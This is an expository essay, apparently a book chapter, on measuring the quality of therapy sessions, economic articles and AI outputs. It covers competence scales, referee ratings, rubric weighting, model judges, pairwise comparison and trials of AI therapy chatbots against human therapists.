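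Both directions of influence therefore seem to be real, and early improvement explains part of the correlation. The two figures don't show which direction is stronger, because one usually spans a week and the other about 50 minutes. One widely used alliance scale may also partly measure symptom improvement, according to *Therapeutic alliance, motivation for change, and mental distress*. And not every study finds that alliance affects later symptoms. In *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a review, the recent studies with the most frequent ratings found no such effect. Three other studies in the review traced the effect of alliance entirely to whether patients did their exposure exercises, in which they deliberately face what they fear. If so, a good alliance helps because it gets patients to use the technique.

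The remaining possibility is that technique matters little. Which therapist a client has accounts for 5% of the variance in outcomes (the therapist effect), so even a perfect score for everything that makes one therapist generally better than another could correlate with individual clients' outcomes at only √0.05 ≈ 0.22. An observed correlation of 0.17 would be close to that limit, which suggests that competence ratings capture a good deal of how therapists differ, and that therapists don't differ much in their results.

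The corrected figure of 0.29 and the 0.278 for alliance both exceed the limit, even though correcting the therapist effect for error in the outcome measure raises the limit to 0.25. Part of these correlations therefore probably comes from the clients. Some people are easy to work with and recover quickly, and their therapists look more competent in the recordings. However, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, found evidence in 152 studies that therapists also contribute to the alliance, and this held when they controlled for who rated the alliance and for study design.

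An experiment could settle the dispute, whereas more correlations won't. Researchers would randomly assign therapists to a course that substantially raises their CTRS scores, or to a waiting list for it, and then randomly assign clients to the therapists. If the trained group's clients recovered better, competence would matter, even if scores and recovery were only weakly correlated within each group. If scores rose by 15 points and clients did no better, the scale would be measuring something that doesn't help them. A chatbot developer could do this more cheaply by giving thousands of users versions of the same model that differ only in technique. The trial comparing a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT came close to this but was too small to settle the matter.

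### What a referee's approval predicts

For an academic economics paper, the closest equivalent to a client's recovery is how other economists later use it. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, matched submissions to four leading economics journals with later citations. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted a paper's citations, and editors followed the recommendations closely.

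This is compatible with Welch's finding that referees often disagree. Noisy recommendations can distinguish between groups of papers even if they are a poor guide to any single paper. Papers that referees like may receive far more citations on average, even if many of them are rarely cited.

But publication itself attracts citations. Suppose referees recommend papers by tossing a coin, the journal publishes the ones they recommend, and appearing in a leading journal raises a paper's citations from 20 to 40. The recommendations would then predict citations very well while carrying no information about quality. Card and DellaVigna start from a model in which citations measure quality without bias, then extend it to allow publication to affect citations directly and citations to differ systematically from quality.

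Another way to deal with the problem is to compare only papers that received the same decision. Cortes and Lawrence did this for the 2014 NeurIPS conference. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but they did correlate among rejected papers that the researchers traced to publication elsewhere. The reviewers were evidently better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Part of the reason may again be the narrow range, since accepted papers, like therapists in a trial, have already been selected.

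Citations are also a debatable measure of quality. Economists cite papers they build on, but they also cite papers because they use the data, want to dispute the result, or work in a crowded field where everybody cites the same few articles. A striking mistake can be cited for years. Referees and the authors who cite a paper also come from the same profession. If economists overrate a fashionable method, referees will recommend papers that use it and other authors will cite them, and the correlation between recommendations and citations will look like evidence that the referees' ratings are valid.

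A pension fund reading the article about rents wants to know whether an editor's approval goes with a more accurate forecast or a better account of the risks, not whether the article will be cited. To test the link with accuracy, a researcher could have editors rate articles on publication, without seeing the authors' names, and compare the ratings with the forecast errors a year later. If the correlation were as low as the one for competence, the study would need about 270 articles with independent forecasts.

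### Quality plus polish

Approval by ordinary readers may be an even weaker guide, because they react to how an article is written as well as to what it says. In a simple model, Cunningham supposes that readers care only about intrinsic quality, *q*, but see a signal that also includes polish, *p*:

*s = q + p*

This does little harm as long as polish takes effort, because an author who has taken the trouble to write clearly has probably also checked the rent figures. Cunningham argues that when language models let everyone produce polish easily, it becomes a worse sign of quality, and readers will rely more on something else, such as the author's reputation.

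The equation alone doesn't imply this. If every article is equally polished, readers can discount the same amount from each, and the remaining differences are in quality. The argument needs a further assumption. It could be that readers perceive the signal with some error, so they lose a useful clue when differences in polish disappear. Or it could be that polish still varies, but for reasons unrelated to quality, such as which language model an author uses.

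The table shows this calculation with invented values. Quality has a variance of 1, and so does polish wherever it varies. At first, quality and polish have a correlation of 0.8. Readers' errors, in the last column, also have a variance of 1.

| Situation | Share of variation that reflects quality, no reader error | The same, with reader error |
|---|---|---|
| Polish is costly and goes with quality | 90% | 70% |
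| Every article is equally polished | 100% | 50% |
| Polish varies but is unrelated to quality | 50% | 33% |

Real readers make errors, so their approval is probably less informative when polishing prose takes little effort, especially while some authors use good language models and others don't. Therapy raters face the same problem. A chatbot can produce a warm, well-phrased reply to every message, and a rater prone to the halo effect may then score its guided discovery too high.

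Easier checking has the opposite effect because, as Cunningham points out, readers who could observe quality directly would not need the author's reputation at all. He thinks language models may turn out to be relatively better at refereeing than at writing, which would help people without credentials. That seems likely for the figures and arithmetic in the article about rents, but much less certain for the decision to give wages one paragraph. Readers may therefore go on relying on reputation for the judgements they find hardest to check.

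Persuasiveness is the kind of polish most likely to mislead a grader, because it changes what readers believe. The rent article could open with a tenant whose new lease is cheaper, use "will fall" instead of "may fall", and put the paragraph on wages at the end. More readers would then expect core inflation of 2.5%, but the forecast would be no more accurate. A clearer explanation of how old leases delay the official figures would also persuade more readers, but for a good reason, because it would help them check the argument.

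A grader could tell these revisions apart by applying each to two articles, one with a sound argument and one with a flaw the grader planted. A revision that helps readers understand should raise their confidence in the sound article and make the flaw in the other easier to spot. If it raises their confidence equally in both, it has only made the writing more persuasive.

In therapy, persuasiveness may be part of what helps. A client who trusts the therapist and expects to get better is more likely to do the homework, which would fit the correlation of 0.35 between credibility and outcome. But a persuasive therapist could lower the client's belief about being a burden from 80 to 55 even if the friends were tired of the client. The homework is a check on this because the friend's reply to the invitation does not depend on how convincing the therapist was.

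## Splitting quality into rubric items

A reader who gives the article about rents a single overall mark may unknowingly let its clear prose make up for the thin paragraph on wages. A *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring an output, makes this harder because the grader has to record a separate verdict on each criterion. The CTRS is a rubric, but economics has no equivalent, so developers who want to grade AI-written analysis have to write their own.

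### From a list of items to one score

The people who write rubric items usually do the same kind of work themselves. For *The AI Productivity Index*, Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) recruited 137 professionals to set tasks from banking, consulting, law and medicine. For each task, an expert wrote about 15 statements that a good answer should satisfy, and a reviewer checked them. In one example, on the purchase of a heating-supplies wholesaler, all ten statements give a number with a narrow margin of error. Few items for judging an article about inflation can be as clear-cut.

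*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes free software for grading with rubrics that handles three kinds of item. A yes-or-no item suits a threshold, such as whether the forecast has a date. A scale suits a matter of degree, such as how well the author explains the delay in official rents. Each level of the scale needs a description, like the anchors of the CTRS. The third kind offers categories without an order, such as too short, about right or too long.

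Items can also be general or specific to a task. General items let a grader compare any two sessions or articles, but they can't cover the details of a particular task, such as rents. Specific items cover those details, but somebody has to write new ones for every assignment. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, combines 93 items that apply to every task with 36 that apply only to some. Its weights range from 0.08% of the total for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

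Most rubrics turn the verdicts into one score by adding up the weights. In Rao and Callison-Burch's version, some items are penalties with negative weights:

*score = (weights of the items met − penalties incurred) / sum of the positive weights*

### A rubric for the inflation article

Suppose a grader has two versions of the article. In version A, the author writes that core inflation "will fall" to 2.5%, uses easy prose and gives wages one paragraph. In version B, the author makes the same case about rents but writes that inflation will "probably" fall to 2.5%, and calculates that it would end the year at 3.1% if other prices rose faster. The calculations make version B hard for a non-specialist to follow.

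| Item | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure matches its source | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The author explains why official rents lag new leases | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The forecast has a number and a date | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The author estimates how far wages and import prices could offset cheaper rents | 1 | No | Yes |
| A non-specialist can follow the argument | 3 | Yes | No |
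| Penalty: the author presents a guess as a certainty | −1 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **8/10 = 80%** | **7/10 = 70%** |
| **Score if the item on wages and import prices has a weight of 3** | | **8/12 = 67%** | **9/12 = 75%** |

Changing the weights in a rubric can change which text wins, even when the texts and the judges' verdicts stay the same. Suppose version A beats version B by ten points. If the rubric's author raises the weight of the fourth item from 1 to 3, version B wins by eight. Either set of weights could be defended, the first by a newspaper editor and the second by a pension fund.

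The rubric also penalises misquoted figures too lightly. An article that misquotes its figures but meets every other requirement loses only two points out of ten, so it scores 80%, the same as version A. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this share "failure score retention", meaning the most that an output can keep after failing one essential item. A grader can lower it by giving the essential item more weight, or by setting a minimum score for that item that high scores elsewhere can't offset, as the trial in paediatric epilepsy clinics did for every item of the CTS-R.

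Equal weights make the problem worse. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing line. But weights that reflect importance don't reliably improve the grades. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared a benchmark's official weights with equal ones in ten settings, and the official weights lowered accuracy in four and made no difference in two. One reason is that an item affects a ranking only if the outputs differ on it. Both versions of the article pass the first three items, so making those items worth 60 points instead of six wouldn't change the order. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) also found little consistent gain from changing the weights while keeping the items and verdicts fixed. New weights can still reverse the order of two closely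 matched articles, as in the table, but over many pairs they may correct about as many rankings as they make wrong.

### Why smaller questions might get steadier answers

The argument for splitting quality into items has several steps.

1. To give an overall mark, a judge has to assess several properties and combine them.
2. Judges combine them differently, and a strong impression of one property affects their view of the others.
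3. A narrow question leaves less to combine, so judges answer it more consistently.
4. A formula then combines the answers in the same way every time.
5. The total therefore depends less on who the judge is than an overall mark does.

The first step is fairly safe, and *Prosa* (2026) gives it as a reason for breaking up a model judge's task. The tutors who rated CBT sessions illustrate the second, since they combined a therapist's good and bad moments in different ways. The fourth step holds by construction, but it moves part of the disagreement to the choice of weights. The editor and the pension fund now have to argue over the weights, or whoever writes the rubric chooses them.

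Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the third step in *TN-Eval*, using the notes that therapists write after sessions. Five therapists helped to list what each part of a note should contain, such as the client's main complaint. Nine others graded notes on 50 conversations, both with marks from 1 to 5 and by checking each listed element or each sentence. The study measured agreement between two graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 if agreement is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance. With checks instead of marks, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.52 for completeness, from 0.16 to 0.49 for conciseness and from 0.18 to 0.62 for faithfulness to the conversation.

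Splitting also reversed one of the results. On the five-point scale for faithfulness, notes by two language models averaged 4.68 and 4.90, while the therapists' own averaged 4.43. When graders compared each sentence with the transcript, the therapists' notes scored 87.0% and the models' 68.5% and 71.8%. The overall marks evidently did not reflect invented or misread details. But whether a transcript supports a sentence is largely a question of fact, and splitting may help less with questions of judgment, such as whether an economist has given wages enough weight.

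The third step is less secure for model judges. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five language models the same rubrics with and without a breakdown into sub-criteria. The breakdown slightly lowered the models' agreement with one another, from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical conversations. They then had one of the five models rewrite the sub-criteria that caused the most disagreement. On the summaries, this raised agreement among the judges to 0.069 above its level with the original rubric, but brought them no closer to human experts. On medical conversations and a set of ordinary dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on the judges' agreement with one another or with the experts. The argument's conclusion is only about reliability, not validity.

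### What a list of items can miss

Much of an article's quality depends on how its parts fit together. Suppose version B includes a calculation showing that inflation could stay at 3.1%, but ends by advising the pension fund to buy bonds as if inflation were certain to fall to 2.5%. Every verdict in the table could stay the same, even though the conclusion ignores the article's best evidence. The rubric could include an item on whether the conclusion follows from the estimates, but a judge would have to weigh the whole argument to answer it.

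Splitting can also make omissions harder to see. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a comparison in which judges with a detailed rubric did better on tasks that demand completeness when they assessed the answer as a whole. The problem may depend partly on which text the judge splits. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) includes one judge that splits an answer into claims and looks for each in a reference answer, and another that splits the reference into claims and looks for each in the answer. Only the second procedure is designed to find what is missing, and it requires a reference answer, which nobody has for the inflation article.

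Items also tend to reward including something, whether or not it is appropriate. If the fourth item only required the author to discuss wages, version A would pass. Even under the stricter wording, an estimate with absurd assumptions would pass. *Current Trends and Opportunities for Competency Assessment in Pharmacy Education* warns that candidates who know the checklist may perform rote-learned steps or change the order of a task to collect points, and that checklists often ignore order and timing. On such a checklist, a therapist who sets homework while the client is still crying would earn the point for homework.

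Rubric designers have tried to score whether something is present separately from whether it is done well. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, has 66 items on what a report covers and 35 on how good the covered material is. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also grade the completeness of financial reports separately from the soundness of their arguments, but they left soundness out of the main score because their two model judges agreed too little about it. This limits what splitting can achieve, because the items judges agree on most readily may reveal the least about how well the work is done.

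Finally, a grader using a fixed list can't reward unexpected merits or penalize unexpected faults. If an author notices that the statistical office is about to change how it samples rents, which would shorten the delay, that may be the most valuable sentence in the article, but it gets no points under the rubric above. Li and colleagues, who built ICBCBench, the set of financial research tasks, acknowledge that contrarian market insights are hard to evaluate automatically. A grader who adds an item after reading such an article has to regrade all the earlier articles.

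### The case for one overall judgement

An experienced reader can notice all of this without listing it in advance, which is the main reason to ask for one overall judgement. Examiners in medicine have long compared such judgements with checklists. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist was the least reliable of three formats. Its scores correlated with examiners' overall ratings at only 0.19, compared with 0.85 for scores on a nine-item scale of broader skills.

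Other evidence favours the checklist. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* studied 45 physicians performing heart scans and found the checklist more reliable than the overall rating. Each item was scored on five points instead of the usual yes or no, which may have made the checklist more reliable. The correlation of 0.85 in the emergency study is also ambiguous, because the halo effect could produce the same figure. Most importantly, an overall mark can't be checked. If two editors give version A an 8 and a 5, you can't tell from the scores whether they disagree about wages or about prose.

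Overall judgement may also suit people better than machines. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, cites earlier work in which an overall score was easier than separate criteria for human raters but harder for a language model. A test at RAND, an American research organisation, points the other way. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of building a model judge:

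- **Single rubric.** The model reads the task, the answer and a description of each possible score, and returns one score.
- **Metaprompting.** A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items.** The model gives a separate yes or no for each required element, and the program adds them up.
- **Criteria decomposition.** A model breaks the rubric into a tree of sub-criteria, and a program tunes their weights on practice answers that a model wrote.
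- **Prompt optimisation.** Software called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on such practice answers.

Dev and colleagues used five language models and four benchmarks: 235 persuasive essays by school students, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. They measured the average gap between each model's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. The table shows the range of this gap across the five models.

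| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split version |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.119–0.136 | 0.136–0.180 (decomposition) |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098–0.146 | 0.196–0.387 (decomposition) |
| DNA orders | 0.038–0.105 | 0.076–0.131 (list of items) |
| Biology answers | 0.120–0.263 | 0.136–0.155 (list of items) |

The single rubric did best overall. Dev and colleagues' main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points on the DNA orders and the harmful requests, mostly reflects better models, because the baseline judges were weaker models that also used a single rubric. On the essays, the single rubric beat decomposition by 0.2 to 4.4 points, depending on the model. On the biology answers, the list of items reduced error for all three smaller models, in one case from 0.263 to 0.155, and slightly increased it for the two larger ones. Smaller models may struggle to consider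 many criteria at once.

The essay test also favoured the single rubric, because the experts had given each essay one overall score and the judges had to reproduce it. A language model had written the sub-criteria. All five judges were non-reasoning models that newer models have since surpassed. The results are a good reason not to add model-written sub-criteria to a rubric that already works, but they are weaker evidence about items that experts write for a particular report.

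### Where the standard comes from

Li and colleagues had financial experts draft a separate 100-point rubric for each of ICBCBench's report assignments. GPT-5.4 refined the structure and wording, and at least three other experts reviewed the result. A typical rubric has 12 to 16 items in four to six groups. The one for a report on banks' digital operations gives 30 points for mapping current practice, 25 for evidence that it works, 20 for systems and organisation, and 25 for diagnosing problems and proposing remedies. Li and colleagues instructed the model judge to give no points for merely mentioning a concept.

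Financial experts also scored some of the reports. Li and colleagues discarded the cases in which the experts' ICC was below zero, but even in the remaining 36 samples, two experts differed by an average of 15.4 points out of 100, compared with 5.8 for different model judges. Li and colleagues call this superhuman stability, but Han and Kim's results suggest that the models agree more because they share habits that experts don't.

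ICBCBench also has a real case in which the weights changed the ranking. On the experts' criteria for the English assignments, an open system running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 82.2 and OpenAI's o3 research tool scored 78.6. In the final score, OpenAI's tool led 71.8 to 65.8. Citations and sources make up a fifth of the final score. The open system has no recorded result for that part, and its total is 80% of its score on the experts' criteria.

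A high rubric score doesn't guarantee factual skill. Grok 3 DeepSearch answered only 10% of the English factual questions correctly, yet its English reports averaged 70.5 on the experts' criteria. The questions and reports were separate tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that the reports contained errors.

In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to do without experts, whose time is expensive. They collected reports from ten AI research products on each of 104 real financial questions and had language models turn the reports into 14,450 yes-or-no items. Three model judges then applied every item to all ten reports on the same question. Luan and colleagues kept the 3,687 items on which the judges agreed about every report, then dropped those that all ten reports passed or all ten failed, which left 2,600. The best product passed 58.6% of these items and the worst passed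 22.2%.

To test the model judges, Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts give verdicts on a sample of 4,052 cases. When the analysts were unanimous and the models were too, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. Pairs of analysts agreed on about 81% of all the cases, with an average kappa of 0.62. That is considerably higher than the 0.33 for NeurIPS committees, which fits the argument for splitting, but the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

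Luan and colleagues call the surviving items "gold", meaning reproducible and informative, not independently proven right. Deriving a standard from existing reports assumes that a good report contains what the existing ones contain. If all ten products' reports on inflation omit wages, probably no item will mention wages. If one does and all ten reports fail it, the last filter removes it. That makes sense for ranking the ten products, but it hides a fault they share. The agreement filter may also remove some of the more important items. In repeated runs with the same judge, verdicts on items about insight changed most often, 10.0% of the time, compared with 6.9% for items about following instructions.

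Wang and colleagues instead used 3,079 human-written Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions, sorted into 99 types. From each type they extracted the questions that analysts keep asking, such as which strengths set a company apart from named competitors and whether those strengths can last. A typical report addressed only 54% of the questions for its type. When the researchers graded AI systems only on the questions that a single source report had covered, completeness scores rose by 10.5 points, and about nine of the 45 pairs of systems swapped places compared with the ranking under the full standard (Kendall's tau = 0.60).

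Pooling many reports makes the standard less dependent on any one analyst, but it still depends on the profession's habits. If nearly all analysts worked from official rents alone, the pooled standard might contain no question about new leases, and the inflation article would get no credit for its main point. Wang and colleagues partly compensate by giving questions that only a minority of reports address twice the weight of common ones, but a question that no analyst has yet asked still gets no weight.

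### Settings that also move the score

Even after fixing the items and weights, a developer must make choices that research papers often don't report. Rao and Callison-Burch's software makes these choices settings. The developer chooses whether to use one judge or several, and whether a yes requires one vote, a majority or all of them. By default, the model judges each item in a separate request, so that its verdict on the prose can't affect its verdict on the figures, and it has to give a reason for every verdict. The developer can also show the model graded examples first.

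One setting determines how the program scores an item when the judge can't tell whether the writing meets it. Suppose the judge can open the sources for version B's figures but not for version A's. If the program skips the item, version A scores 6 out of 8, or 75%, and beats version B's 70%. If the program counts the item as failed, version A scores 6 out of 10, or 60%, and loses.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested different settings for model judges on invented chatbot conversations, each graded on six rubric items. Using more judges, removing the graded examples or no longer shuffling the answer options changed the share of correct verdicts by about five percentage points at most, and a change that helped one model sometimes hurt another. The choice of model mattered far more. With the default settings, Gemini 3 Flash gave the reference answer 60.4% of the time, and the small open model Llama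 3.1 8B did so 19.4% of the time. They also graded three AI research tools on 65 questions with 931 weighted items. Two model judges ranked the tools in the same order, but the gap between first and second was statistically significant with only one of the judges.

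## Blind comparison of two outputs

In a *blind comparison*, a grader reads two outputs, such as two articles about inflation, and picks the better one without knowing who or what produced either. Unlike a rubric, this doesn't require anyone to choose items, weights and a scale beforehand. Developers of language models like the method because it can show that a new model is better than the previous one, even if nobody can describe a perfect article.

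### Why choosing can be easier than scoring

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory of comparative judgement in 1927. He assumed that a judge's impression of the same work's quality varies from one occasion to the next, so the weaker of two essays sometimes looks better. This happens more often when the essays are close in quality, which means the share of comparisons each one wins indicates how far apart they are, without any judge having to score them. Exam researchers later applied the idea to marking. Teachers see two scripts at a time and choose the better one, and software turns their choices into a scale.

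Judges who only pick the better of two outputs don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means, so differences in strictness don't affect their choices. In the earlier example of three raters and five CBT sessions, Rater B scored every session ten points higher than Rater A. If A and B had to pick the better session in each of the ten possible pairs, they would agree on all ten. Rater C's scores were much closer to A's, but C would agree with A on only eight pairs.

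But strictness may account for only a small part of the disagreement between judges. In Cortes and Lawrence's model of reviewers' scores at the 2014 NeurIPS conference, differences in strictness had a variance of 0.24, while reviewers' differing opinions of the same paper had a variance of 1.27. Comparisons would have removed the differences in strictness, about a sixth of the total disagreement, but not the differences of opinion. Two supervisors who disagree about whether a skilful exercise on a minor thought deserves credit will still disagree when they compare the session with another.

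### Turning wins into a scale

The usual way to convert choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a strength, and the gap between two strengths determines how often one output beats the other. If articles A and B have strengths *a* and *b*:

*probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))*

If A wins 70% of comparisons, we can solve for the gap:

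*a − b = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85*

Suppose judges have compared a third article, C, only with B, and B wins 60% of the time. The gap between B and C is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap between A and C should be about 1.25, so the model predicts that A would beat C in 78% of comparisons. Multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by odds of 3 to 2 gives the same answer, 7 to 2.

The observed win rates are only estimates. If A wins 14 comparisons out of 20, its win rate is 70%, but a split at least that lopsided would occur more than one time in ten even if the two articles were equally good.

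Placing many articles on one scale takes a lot of comparisons, because a choice carries less information than a score. If each article has *n* comparisons against closely matched opponents, and the articles' true strengths have a variance of *v*, then roughly:

*reliability = v / (v + 4/n)*

With *v* = 1, an article one standard deviation above average would beat an average one 73% of the time. Each article would need 16 comparisons for a reliability of 0.8 and 36 for 0.9. Pairs of very unequal quality would require more comparisons, since a predictable result adds little information.

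Each comparison counts for two articles, so 100 articles would need 800 comparisons for a reliability of 0.8. If an article takes an hour to read and judges reread both articles each time, that is 1,600 hours. Six editors scoring every article would take 600 hours, and their reliability would also be about 0.8 if they agreed as well as the six CBT tutors did on the CTS-R. Comparison is easier to justify for short school essays than for long articles or hour-long recordings, unless the developer has only two or three models to compare.

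### Why graders should not know the author

Knowing who wrote something can change how people read it. TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* describes an experiment in which nearly 2,000 people read the same messages between a therapist and an imaginary client with depression. Some participants were told that the therapist was human and others that it was a chatbot. The chatbot groups overwhelmingly perceived the messages as judgmental.

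Hiding the source removes this bias. It may also make the result less relevant to practice, because clients usually know when they are using a chatbot. If the therapist's questions about the two friends sound caring from a person but judgmental from a chatbot, a blinded rater can score the wording correctly and still overestimate how well the client would take it.

Even when names are removed, graders who know that an AI system is involved may look for signs of it. Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer (2026), in *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, didn't tell their graders about the AI. Twelve experienced supervisors read the transcript of a volunteer discussing a relationship problem with a version of ChatGPT. They rated the therapist as moderately competent, with weaknesses in pacing and in "joining", family therapists' term for building a working relationship with the client. Because they read only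 one transcript, their ratings are weak evidence of how the model would do with other clients.

### Experts comparing human and AI work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied blind comparison to a wide range of office work. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done, and a typical task would take an expert seven hours.

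For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Each of seven models attempted each task three times, and three experts graded every attempt, so each model's work was compared with the human's 1,980 times. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading the seven models one pair at a time would have taken nearly 14,000 hours.

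Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. The experts judged its work better than or as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons and preferred the human's in the other 52.4%. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the result shows where AI stood in 2025.

Presentation seems to have influenced the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, including how its files looked, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client would be right to count an unreadable slide as a fault.

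The experts could sometimes have guessed which model wrote an output, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but didn't edit the style or content, because that would have changed the work being tested.

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model judge to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If a grader only has to pick one of two pieces of work, chance agreement is 50%, so the model judge was 16 points above chance and the experts were 21 points above it. The researchers still recommend human experts and do not consider the model judge a full substitute.

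The article about rents would fit this format well, since two authors can receive the same request and data. A therapy session would not fit it well, because GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions and end with a single submission, and the benchmark excludes work that depends on communication between people.

### Therapists and chatbots on the same scale

In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues tested AI systems in whole sessions. Limbic, the company behind the study, sells the system. Since August 2026, Limbic has offered an AI-led CBT service with clinician supervision to patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people.

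In the trial, 227 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety were each randomly assigned to a live text conversation with an ordinary language model, the same model with Limbic's software added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial* compares the software to a supervisor who sits between the client and the model. The software checks the client's messages for emotional states and safety risks, revises the model's draft replies, and guides the session through the stages of CBT. Then 22 clinicians scored the anonymised transcripts on the CTRS.

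By the company's account, the models with Limbic's software beat both the therapists and the ordinary models on every aspect of competence that the clinicians assessed. Their average CTRS score was 43% higher than the ordinary models' average. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the sessions were good, because it could reflect a rise from 28 to 40, which is the usual pass mark, or from 42 to 60, which is near the top of the scale. In direct comparisons on criteria such as structure and avoiding harm, clinicians preferred the models with Limbic's software to the ordinary models 83% of the time, a Bradley–Terry gap of about 1.59.

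The trial provides less evidence about human therapists than its number of participants suggests. Emora Health, which also provides mental health care, points out that the trial had only six therapists, who conducted 26 sessions. Limbic reports that 74.3% of AI sessions scored higher than the top tenth of human sessions. If the human sessions in that comparison are the same 26, the top tenth is two or three sessions.

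The small group also limits how much can be concluded from the finding that clients rated the AI and the human therapists about equally, which Limbic describes as parity. A study with 26 people in one group and 201 in the other has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate preference for the humans or for the AI.

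Therapist Brief, a newsletter for therapists, calls the system promising but unproven. Its writers want independent researchers to repeat the study, since the lead authors work for the company that built the system. They also note that the study does not establish how the AI's clinical outcomes compare with those of standard therapy, how often it harms clients or how many clients drop out.

The trial provides evidence that clinicians who read a text conversation without knowing its source recognise the AI's part as competent CBT. But a CTRS score partly measures structure, and Limbic's software steers each session from agenda to close, so it should do well on that scale. Competence ratings also predict only weakly whether clients recover. In *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, an expert group names the confusion of conversational competence with clinical efficacy as its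 central concern about such tools. A single session also can't show how the therapist handles a client who comes back without having done the homework.

Text may also favour language models. In *MyMentorLLM* (2026), a system for training therapists with simulated patients, simulated text sessions scored well above the human range on the CTRS. Sessions in which the models produced speech directly scored close to the human reference and below the threshold for competence. One explanation in the paper is that direct speech preserves hesitations and uneven pacing, which make the therapist sound less polished. The result is tentative because no blinded supervisors rated these sessions, but it is relevant to Limbic's new service, which treats patients by telephone.

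An earlier comparison on the same scale favoured the human. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025) describes a study in which 75 mental health professionals and trainees read two text transcripts based on identical scenarios, one with a human therapist and one with ChatGPT-3.5, by then an old model. Twenty-nine percent of the raters considered the human highly effective, and fewer than 10% said the same of the chatbot. The human was one psychiatrist experienced in CBT, according to Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025). More raters would have made the comparison of these two transcripts more precise, but wouldn't have shown how other therapists or sessions would compare.

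The choice of human therapists for comparison can even reverse the result. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* compared a chatbot's competence ratings, based on one session with each of 65 young adults, with published ratings of human therapists. Overall, the chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below the therapists. Compared with therapists in the six studies with the best methods, the difference was only 0.08 and not significant, while compared with those in five studies of medium quality, the chatbot scored 0.52 higher. It must have done much worse in comparison with the remaining six. Every comparison used the same chatbot sessions, so the differences come from the human studies, where raters may have been more or less generous and clients easier or harder to treat.

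### Replies to the same client

One way to make a comparison fair is to have both therapists answer the same client at the same moment. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, did this with transcripts of acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT that teaches people to accept difficult thoughts and act on their values. They picked emotional moments from real German-language sessions, had language models write the next reply, and compared each reply with the therapist's own.

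Eleven mental health professionals each rated ten pairs of replies in random order, without knowing which reply in each pair came from GPT-5.2 and which from the therapist. A model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated the same pairs. The table shows the average overall scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who rated the replies | Human therapist | GPT-5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.52 | 5.30 | 1.78 |
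| Model judge | 4.47 | 6.65 | 2.18 |

The model judge scored both sources too high, especially GPT-5.2, but it put them in the same order as the professionals did. Kamber and colleagues conclude that it is reliable for ranking, but with only two sources, random guessing would get the order right half the time. They also report strong correlations, from 0.72 to 0.86, between the judge's scores and the professionals', but these may mostly reflect the gap between GPT-5.2 and the therapists. If both the judge and the professionals ranked all ten of GPT-5.2's replies above all ten of the therapists', the rank correlation across the 20 replies would be about 0.75 even if they disagreed completely about which of GPT-5.2's replies were best.

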